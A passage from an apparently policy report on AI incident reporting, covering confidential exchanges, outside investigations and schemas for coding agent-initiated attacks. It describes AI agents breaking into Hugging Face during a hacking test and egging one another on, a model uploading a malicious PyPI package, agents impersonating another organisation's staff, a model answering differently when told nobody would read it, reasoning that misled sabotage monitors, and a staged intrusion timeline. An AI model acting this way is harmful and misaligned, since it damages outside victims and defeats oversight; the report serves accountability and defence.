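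The deadlines also need a clear starting point. If they had run from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face, its confidential report would have been due on 24 July and its public report on 19 August. Google's break-ins took place in May, so a 30-day rule could have made them public months before September, but only if Google had noticed them promptly.

The alliance had more than 120 members when it published the draft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). In early September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and the alliance does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

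The US government may set up a reporting process before SAFE does. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. SAFE would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers", so a developer might have to report the same incident to both SAFE and the government.

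### Confidential reporting in other industries

The drafters took NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions, which make it easier to see how close the resemblance is.

| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim | SAFE draft | NASA's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Member organisations, to a neutral exchange | Pilots and other individuals, to NASA |
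| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Security | Safety |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm and some near misses | Mainly unsafe situations and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary to join, with duties for members | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential at first | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Shared guidance, some public reports | Shared reports without names |

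The table leaves out legal protection, which is probably the biggest difference. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* says the aviation system has received more than one million reports because NASA holds the data instead of the regulator, people's identities are removed, and reporters are offered immunity from enforcement action. SAFE has no formal safe harbour (a rule that shields a company from penalties or lawsuits over what it reports). Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But the developers with the most to lose had not joined, so the other members' reaction is weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Google would report under these terms.

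Removing names would also work less well for AI developers. There are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A report about agents that attacked an AI platform to cheat on a hacking test would point to OpenAI even without naming the company.

The nine industries that Wei and Heim studied offer some support for voluntary reporting. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. Reports from one group can fill gaps in another's. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in its database and added details to another 7%.

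An AI exchange could similarly collect reports from cloud providers, victims and testing companies such as Irregular. SAFE invites many of these groups to take part, so Hugging Face could report an intrusion even if OpenAI did not join. However, a developer whose agents have broken into another company has more reason to hide the incident than a pilot who hits a bird, because the developer may face lawsuits and lose customers.

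Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with several goals may need several reporting systems. An agency could run a confidential system for learning from incidents, while a separate one lets citizens report harm and triggers audits.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wants reporting to be mandatory and outsiders to investigate the most serious cases. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, its September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from developers, victims, independent researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons.

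The brief recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly;
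7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The second recommendation matters most for the 2026 cases, because the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have explained in detail were carried out by their own models during tests. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker and might have settled who was behind the RubyGems packages.

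The recommendations for investigations and safe harbours could conflict. A company may report early because the law protects it, then find that investigators have published the evidence a victim needs to sue. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests a possible compromise. The law would protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, but would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, which independent auditors could help detect. This is better than protection alone, which would also benefit a company that reported only the convenient parts of an incident.

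### The investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face intrusion shows most clearly so far what outsiders can add. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the first set, found with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board.

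To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Someone reading a completed form cannot run this check, because the form gives the company's conclusions without the records behind them. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and read the agents' original reasoning, so they could form their own view of the motive.

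Their access was limited. The agreement covered seven questions, about the models, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

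The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the quality of OpenAI's planned repairs. A regulator comparing developers would want to know about all three, and for the first two it would still rely largely on reports from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

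OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and stated whether important information was missing. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. OpenAI also removed some details about how the main model was trained and used.

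Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. GovAI's proposal would reduce that pressure, since a company could not avoid a mandatory investigation by refusing to invite anyone.

Another problem was that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-looking description. Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied, but they could not rule it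 out. A future investigation could at least use another developer's model to check the analysis.

### Anthropic's agreements with METR

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for its own four incidents. It gave METR an initial eight weeks, with the option of an extension, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and it allowed employees to share confidential information. METR could therefore look for a wider pattern of behaviour, which was outside the scope of its work at OpenAI. The agreement helped even before METR had reported anything, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR.

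In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement in which a METR team assesses the company's risks with access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers receive company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

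These terms are much stronger than earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

Deeper access does not always give the public more evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had announced in October. It said it wanted to remove material that could help other developers advance faster. The number of servers an agent broke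 into is far less useful to a competitor, so an incident report might need fewer redactions.

Outside investigators can become targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. METR calls both events near misses, although the theft of a working key is an ordinary security incident. An exchange such as SAFE could be a more attractive target because it would hold details of many companies' weaknesses.

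### Confidential evidence and public comparison

The main objection to both approaches is that the public cannot compare developers using evidence it never sees. SAFE could tell its members that agents often escape through badly configured test environments without saying which developer had the most escapes. An investigation can name the developer, but it covers only one company's incidents, and its terms vary from company to company. For instance, OpenAI's investigators could not assess the extent of the damage, so their findings could not support a comparison with Anthropic on that measure.

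Supporters of confidentiality reply that companies disclose more when they have protection, and that a public table based on what companies choose to reveal would be misleading. The 2026 cases partly support this. OpenAI let the investigators read more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, which it probably would not have attached to a public form. But Anthropic published the transcript of its PyPI incident without such protection.

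Companies may also disclose an incident because someone else is about to. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published reports on the same day in November, although no regulator required them to. Neely argues that each was candid because it knew the other would publish, while conceding that two reports are weak evidence for a general claim.

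That pressure works only if the victim knows about the incident and is willing to speak. It does nothing for near misses that only the developer has seen, which is where confidentiality is most useful. It would therefore make sense to require developers to publish a short record whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation, giving the developer's name, the model version, the dates, the safeguards in force and the damage. Developers would send transcripts and reports of near misses to a confidential body, and in the most serious cases independent investigators would check the public record against the transcripts.

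Such a body would have to keep each company's number of near misses confidential too, so that developers would not be penalised for candour.

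## How to record whether an agent or a human initiated an action

An agent-initiated action is a step the model selected without a human asking for it. A human-initiated action is a step a person ordered or approved, even if a model carried it out. Regulators need to tell the two apart because the remedies differ. A developer can ban a customer who orders an attack, but if the model initiated the attack, the developer has to change the model or the conditions it runs in.

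Many incidents include both agent-initiated and human-initiated actions, so a single field with only those two options would leave out part of what happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets and approved the most important moves, such as going from scouting a network to attacking it. A single label for the whole campaign would hide either the people's role or how much Claude did without them.

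A percentage would not show who initiated an action, because it depends on what one counts. Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's speed, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The operators accounted for only about 3–5% of the time in these examples, yet they decided whether to attack and what to steal. Some security specialists were sceptical of Anthropic's report, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

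### Six questions for the record

A record can describe such a mixture if it asks about each decision separately:

1. Who set the goal?
2. Who chose the target?
3. Who chose the step?
4. Who approved it?
5. What did the agent have permission to do?
6. What had people told the agent about its surroundings?

The goal and the target can come from different sources. In the Opus 4.7 incident, people set the goal, but the model chose the real company it attacked.

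The questions about who chose and approved a step need "another agent" as a possible answer. In the espionage campaign, one part of the system split the attack into tasks and gave them to Claude sub-agents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 agent incidents, reports that during the Hugging Face intrusion, a hesitating agent went ahead after another agent posted "GO authorization arrived!" If the form offered only "approved" and "not approved", a coder might record that message as an approval, even though no person had approved the step.

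An agent can have the technical access to make a change without having permission to make it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a case in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. The agent bypassed the rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

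The answer also depends on whose permission counts. The spies allowed Claude to steal data, but Anthropic and the victims did not. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore record whose rule the agent broke in each incident, such as the user's, the developer's or an outside party's. Public sources rarely contain enough information about permissions. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, the field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records, so developers would have to supply this information.

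The record should state what people told the agent, who supplied any false information, and whether they knew it was false, because false information can explain an otherwise puzzling step. The spies claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic also gave Claude false information about internet access, but did so by mistake, in its prompts.

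### Three cases coded

The table applies the questions to the Hugging Face intrusion, Claude Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package to PyPI, and the espionage campaign.

| Question | Hugging Face | PyPI | Espionage | Where careful coders would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | OpenAI staff set a hacking test | Anthropic set an exercise built by Irregular | The spies | Whether attacking Hugging Face was a new goal or a means to the old one |
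| Target | The agents | Claude | The spies | Whether Claude chose its own targets inside each victim's network |
| Step | The agents | Claude | Mostly Claude | Whether a document in the PyPI exercise suggested the attack |
| Approval | No person, but agents encouraged one another | Nobody | The spies, at a few points | Whether approving a stage approves every step in it |
| Permission | To install software, without internet access | No stated limits on targets | From the spies, but not from Anthropic or the victims | Whether silence about limits amounts to permission |
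| Information about surroundings | Some agents' reasoning called the attack out of scope | A simulation with no internet access | Defensive security testing | Whether OpenAI had told its agents the limits or they had inferred them |

According to the document in the PyPI exercise, a user at the fictional company would regularly install a Python package. Nobody had yet registered the package's name, and Claude decided to register it and upload malicious code under it. Anthropic is unsure whether this was an intended solution. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether Claude chose the step or the exercise's designers had suggested it.

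Approval is difficult to record in the espionage case. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude extracted password hashes, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results. An operator reviewed the findings only after this, and then approved what to take out of the network. The final transfer was therefore human-initiated, but the creation of the hidden account was agent-initiated unless the operator's general order to collect data already covered it.

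Much of this disagreement would go away if coders recorded approval only when a person knew about that kind of step beforehand and agreed to it. OpenAI's decision in June to let a run continue after an alert would then not count as approval of the later attack on Hugging Face. It would still belong in the record as a human decision about oversight.

### What existing codes would record

The autonomy field in ETSI's AICIE records only the system's maximum autonomy, so all three cases could receive the highest value, "human-out-of-the-loop". A reporter who went by what happened in the espionage campaign might instead choose "human-in-the-loop", because operators approved the main steps. AICIE also has an optional field for whether the incident was linked to the AI system "in an unintended or wrongful way". This field covers both accidents and misuse, so reporters could tick it for both the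 Hugging Face intrusion and the espionage campaign, and only the free text would show the difference.

The Agent Incident Registry, which Anaconda researchers compiled from public disclosures, has a field for who acted.

| Value | Records |
|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 |
| The AI was the target | 69 |
| A human acted on the AI's output | 36 |
| The source only elicited a response | 2 |

The values are mutually exclusive, and an agent counts as having acted if it makes the consequential request without a human choice in between. All three cases would probably be coded as "the agent acted". That code would be correct, but a regulator couldn't learn from it that spies directed one of the agents and that the other two cases happened in developers' tests.

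The registry also codes autonomy as the highest level of independent action shown in the event, regardless of the product's advertised maximum. This is more informative than AICIE's rule. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as "assistant" because the user had started the interaction. A Replit coding agent that deleted a live database counts as "semi-autonomous" because it ran several commands without approval, but within a task a user had given it. The espionage campaign falls between "approval-gated" and "semi-autonomous" because people approved some moves but not every command.

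The registry's treatment of uncertainty is worth copying. It flags 113 of its 487 records (23%) as debatable on who acted, and calculates how much they could change its results. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved actual harm, but that share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42% depending on how the debatable records are coded. A regulator that published such a range would show how much its totals depended on contested coding.

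Other databases separate the three cases better. The causal taxonomy described in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* records whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible, and whether the act was intentional. It would classify the espionage campaign as human and intentional, but would omit how independently Claude acted. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) has separate fields for the developer and the deployer, and the deployer can be an attacker. These fields show whether a developer was running its own agent. OpenAI would be listed in both for the Hugging Face intrusion, while the spies would be listed as the deployer in the espionage campaign.

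### Coding by incident, stage or action

The six questions can apply to a whole incident, to each stage, or to every action. Anthropic numbered 1,881 actions in the PyPI incident and marked seven main periods or events on a timeline, which gives an idea of how much work each option would take.

| Level | Answers needed for the PyPI incident | Cost | What the record loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 6 | Low, even for a victim with little information | The order of decisions, and any mixture of human and agent choices |
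| Stage | 42 | Moderate, but the coder needs a reliable timeline | Exceptions within a stage |
| Action | 11,286 | More than 31 hours at one minute per action, with a full transcript | Little detail, but routine steps can bury the important ones |

Applying the same method to Hugging Face's 17,600 recovered actions would require more than 105,000 answers. Many of the answers would be repetitive, since the agents chose nearly all the steps themselves.

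Counting actions can also distort comparisons. Reading ten files would count as ten agent-initiated actions if the agent used ten commands, but as only one if it used a single command. A spy's two-minute approval would also count as one action, even if it allowed hours of attacks.

Stage coding suits the espionage campaign because the AI's independence varied between phases. A single label for the incident would lose this pattern, and thousands of action labels would make it hard to see. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases and describes the AI's role in each. People did most of the work in the first phase, choosing targets and deceiving Claude about its task. Claude then scouted the networks almost independently, but needed authorisation to start exploiting the weaknesses it found. It wrote the final documentation by itself.

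But developers could divide the same attack into different stages. A developer that split scouting into three stages would report more agent-initiated stages than one that counted it as a single stage. Their totals would be comparable only if all developers used the same list of stages.

The best compromise would be to code each stage and add separate entries for a few decisive actions, including the first contact with an outside system, the first unauthorised access, the first damage and every human approval. This would keep the record short while still showing the most important actions. For the PyPI incident, the separate entries would include action 30, when Claude reached the internet, and the later steps in which it published the package and used stolen credentials.

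### How closely coders agree

A regulator can compare these codes only if different people reading the same evidence usually give the same answers. Simple percentage agreement can exaggerate how well a code works, because coders sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label 100 actions as agent-initiated or human-initiated and agree on 80. If each coder uses each label half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

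Kappa can be very low even when coders agree on nearly every case, if almost all the cases have the same answer. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of responses to AI incidents. They agreed on 97% of the records about whether a response involved conflict-of-interest protections, but kappa was only 0.17 because such responses were rare and chance agreement was already 96.4%. Coding each action in the Hugging Face intrusion would have the same problem. If both coders labelled 99% of the actions agent-initiated, they would agree on about 98% even if each chose the other 1% at random.

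The closest measurement to who initiated an action comes from Wang and colleagues, who reported a kappa of 0.95 on 139 incidents for coding an agent's autonomy as low or high. Autonomy is low if the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes, and high if the agent leads while the user delegates, approves or observes. All three cases in this section would count as high. The coders agreed so well partly because they had only two levels to choose from. Wang and colleagues used two levels because incident reports rarely describe details such as approval requirements consistently enough for finer coding.

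Coders tend to agree less on harder judgements. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently read reports of ten incidents. Their weighted kappa, which counts near-matches as partial agreement, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk levels. For causes, including whether the harm was intentional, the study measured only exact matches, without correcting for chance agreement. With only ten incidents, changing one label could move some of the agreement rates by ten percentage points.

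Training and clear rules seem to help raters agree. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters labelled a pilot set of service failures, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rulebook. A later check on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89 for the root cause (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). The categories were largely technical, such as infrastructure and configuration failures, so the result may not carry over to judgements about whether an agent or a human chose an attack. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers incidents involving children, reports a check of 150 cases that found acceptable agreement on types of harm but only moderate agreement on how the AI had failed.

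Some studies give no figure for agreement between labelers. The Agent Incident Registry's second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the compilers rightly did not present the result as independent agreement. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of coding agents, had one labeler and makes no claim about reliability.

Language models could save experts much of the work of detailed coding. In the MIT study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time when researchers repeated a classification. With revised instructions, its answers agreed with the experts' joint answers at least as well as the experts had originally agreed with each other. But the researchers had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result needs to be checked on new ones.

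### A model's stated reasoning as evidence of intent

An agent's transcript often includes reasons for its actions, but these may not be enough to fill in an intent field. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat these reasons as the model's account of its behaviour, and rate the evidence for who acted separately from the evidence for why. They have high confidence that agents carried out the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents, but only medium confidence in the explanations of why the agents did so.

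Anthropic's PyPI investigation shows why the two ratings should be separate. There was never any doubt that Claude had uploaded the package, but Anthropic later revised its explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

To test Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation, researchers replayed parts of the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, this evidence raised how often it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route only when the researchers added a line stating plainly that the host was on the public internet.

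The model's answers were also unreliable. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases in an ordinary interview, but in 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read. An investigator's wording can therefore affect the entry in an intent field. The difference does not prove that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning.

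Stated reasoning is still useful. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its behaviour fitted its stated assumption much better than in the PyPI case. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other evidence, partly because researchers have less experience interpreting replays and measurements of a model's internal activity.

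A model used to fill in incident records should first code an agent's actions without seeing the agent's reasoning, which could mislead it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

A schema should make any field for the agent's intent optional, accept "unknown" as an answer, and ask coders for their evidence and how confident they are. In an older set of 100 classified incidents, the AI Incident Database lists the probable intent as accidental in 72, deliberate or expected in four, and unclear in 24. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such uncertainty is unavoidable in incident reporting.

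A single intent field would also work poorly for the Hugging Face intrusion, because some of the agents on the message board refused to join the attack. One called it "clearly unethical". A single entry for the whole group would leave out either the agents that attacked or those that declined.

### Human decisions behind agent-initiated actions

Labeling an incident "agent-initiated" can hide the part people played in it. No person directed the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI staff had set up the test without the usual safeguards. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, and that an internal team had noticed problems as early as late May but did not get an adequate response.

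AISI's staff had not specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts didn't state which systems the model could attack. All these choices affected what the agents did, but a field that records who chose each step would not include them.

CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* lists failures of human oversight separately from AI failures. A coder who had to choose only one would record the Hugging Face intrusion incompletely, because it involved both.

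Recording human decisions could have the opposite effect if coders attributed every incident to human failure. People build and configure every AI system, so a coder can always find an earlier human choice. But the model's own behaviour also matters. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that left them with no permitted solution, but others took similar actions with correct instructions. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The models faced the same exercise, so human decisions about the test can't explain the difference.

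The record should keep the label "agent-initiated" for the step and list the relevant human decisions beside it. For each safeguard that was missing or switched off, the developer would say who was responsible for it, whether its absence was deliberate, and when anyone first noticed a problem. A regulator could then see that two agents had chosen the same kind of attack, but one developer had ignored a warning and the other had received none.

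Companies have an incentive to blame the test environment, which protects the model's reputation, or to blame the model, which draws attention away from the staff who supervised it. Someone outside the company should therefore check both entries in serious cases.

### What would settle the choice of level

An experiment could show whether detailed coding is worth the time it takes. Several people would independently answer the six questions about the same incidents, first for the whole incident, then for each stage and finally for each action. They would need transcripts, because press accounts rarely show who approved a step. Researchers would measure the coders' agreement on each question (kappa), the time each level took, and how often a finer level changed a finding that a regulator would act on.

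If stage codes captured nearly all the human approvals and independent attacks found at the action level, regulators could require only stage codes and save developers a lot of work. If stage codes often missed them, regulators would need action codes, at least for serious incidents. A question on which trained coders still disagreed at every level would be unsuitable for comparing companies.

The people coding the incidents should include outsiders and staff from several developers. If a company's own staff consistently blamed the test environment while everyone else blamed the model, high agreement among the staff would be weak evidence that their coding was accurate.

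There may not yet be enough material to test whether coders can tell agent-initiated actions from human-initiated ones. The interval around the 0.89 result was wide even with 31 incidents, and few developers have published full transcripts of a break-in. Researchers could start with Anthropic's published PyPI transcript and add runs from simulated versions of the 2026 incidents. They would also need attacks directed by people, such as the espionage campaign. Without those attacks, almost every answer would be "agent-initiated", and kappa would be a poor measure of whether coders could tell the difference.

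## How to record the attack path and the damage to the victim

A record of an attack has to name each step and measure the harm, as well as show who chose each step. Security teams already have vocabularies for the steps and the harm, and a regulator could reuse four of them.

### What the existing vocabularies contribute

MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour sorted by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of the attack, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has an ID number, so two companies that report T1003 both mean that the intruder copied credentials from an operating system. MITRE's ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems. ATT&CK covers most of the Hugging Face intrusion because the agents exploited ordinary servers, but a record of EchoLeak would need ATLAS.

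ATT&CK works well for individual steps, even when an AI carries them out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified 13,873 actions from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and every action fitted an existing category. But ATT&CK has no ID for an AI that links the steps and changes course without a person. The Chinese espionage campaign received the maximum risk score, even though dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many techniques as its 30. A regulator that judged attacks by the number of techniques would have missed what made this campaign dangerous.

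STIX is a format for exchanging such information between computers. An older version of its specification, from the standards body OASIS, defines nine kinds of object and the relationships between them. A report can link an object for the incident to another for the attacker. Any compatible program can read the result, but a regulator would still have to decide which facts companies must include. ETSI's *Structured threat information sharing* (2022) covers STIX 2.1 and names MISP as the main open-source platform for sharing threat information. Many response teams therefore already have suitable software.

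VERIS, from the telecoms company Verizon, has closed lists for four parts of an incident: the actor, the action, the asset affected, and the attribute of that asset that was harmed (its confidentiality, integrity or availability). Verizon (2026) uses it to combine data from almost a hundred contributors for an annual report on data breaches. Verizon keeps the lists in a separate file from the schema so that it can update them more often, which is a sensible way to keep closed lists current. Organisations can also adapt VERIS, as the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* does, but records made with different adaptations may no longer match.

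The main weakness of VERIS is that it does not record the order of events. If a record lists an external actor, malware and a server, the external actor did not necessarily put the malware on the server. According to the VERIS documentation, the entries show only what occurred at some point in the same incident. Verizon has considered adding the sequence in version 2.0.

ATT&CK describes the attack path and VERIS describes the effect on the victim, so the two complement each other. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects* includes a method for linking ATT&CK techniques to VERIS records, although the Center acknowledges that some VERIS values do not map cleanly.

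### An AI agent among the VERIS actor types

VERIS requires an actor in every record. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* defines three types. External actors come from outside the organisation and its partners, internal actors are employees and other staff, and partners are third parties that have a business relationship with the organisation. Verizon joked on the same page in 2024 that it would not be adding "Evil AGI" to the list. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest edition of its breach report, uses the same three types.

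A coder recording the damage to Hugging Face would most naturally class OpenAI's agents as "external", because they came from outside and Hugging Face had given them no special trust. But OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so the coder could argue for "partner". OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets on 19 July. For that damage, "internal" would be the closest match, even though agents are not staff.

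VERIS's motive and action lists are also hard to apply to an attack that no person intended. *Actor Variables* offers the motive "not applicable" for unintentional actions, but VERIS defines hacking as an intentional attempt to access or harm systems. A coder who chose both "not applicable" and hacking would produce a record that contradicts itself. STIX has a similar problem, because its older specification defines a threat actor as malicious.

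It would be best to keep the three types for the actor's relationship to the victim and add a separate field for the kind of actor, with values such as person, organised group, AI agent and unknown. Hugging Face could then have entered "external" and "AI agent" on 16 July and left the developer's name as unknown. If "AI agent" were a fourth type instead, a company's own support agent that deleted files would be recorded the same way as another company's agent that broke in.

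### The Hugging Face intrusion in named stages

Published accounts divide the intrusion differently, so a program could not match the stages in one account to those in another. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Schneier, has two stages, first reaching a base on other parties' systems and then entering Hugging Face from it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* groups the stages by day in a diagram. Elastic, a security software company, summarises the path as abusing a processing server, stealing credentials and moving between groups of servers.

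The table below uses ATT&CK's tactics instead, with times from OpenAI's technical report.

| Time (UTC) | Stage | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 08:30 | Resource development | Ran code in a customer's workspace at Modal, which became their base |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Reconnaissance | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Initial access | Made a production server return confidential settings |
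| 11 July, 05:04 | Credential access | Shared working production credentials on their message board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Execution | Ran their own command on a production server |
| 11 July, 17:58 | Command and control | Received results from several servers they controlled |
| 11 July, evening | Privilege escalation | Gained full control of a production machine |
| 12 July, early | Lateral movement | Started their own workloads in connected groups of servers |
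| 12 July, by 17:28 | Exfiltration | Copied a 731 MB private file out of Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Impact | Changed a private code repository, without reaching live services |

This version reveals little that would help an attacker, but a regulator could compare it with a similar table from Anthropic or Google. It also shows the attack's speed, which a count of techniques would not. The agents ran a command about eleven and a half hours after first obtaining confidential data, then moved through several more stages that evening.

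Even with a fixed list of stages, the same stage can get different dates under different rules. Under VERIS, exfiltration starts when non-public data first leave the victim's systems, which would be 04:38 on 11 July, when the server returned its settings. In the table, it starts with the first large private file, and noze's diagram places it on 13 July, when the agents copied the source code. The dates for the base at Modal also differ. Hugging Face's recovered log begins six hours before OpenAI's first confirmed code execution there, possibly because the log includes attempts that had not yet worked.

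Failed attempts should not count as completed stages. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune. If failed attempts counted, an agent that tried every method on ATT&CK's list could appear to have got further than one that broke in at the first attempt. An incident report could list each stage as attempted or completed.

The recorded path may also change as the investigation continues. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that the intruder had used two ways of running code on its servers. Its later timeline describes one of them as a way of reading files. An initial record would therefore have listed "execution" twice, and the final record only once.

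### Measuring the damage

VERIS has an impact section, which Infosec Institute's *Threat hunting* describes as covering the type of loss, its estimated size and the overall effect on the organisation. To compare developers, a regulator would also need fixed units. The table shows some proposed units, applied to Hugging Face.

| Measure | Unit | Who knows it | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
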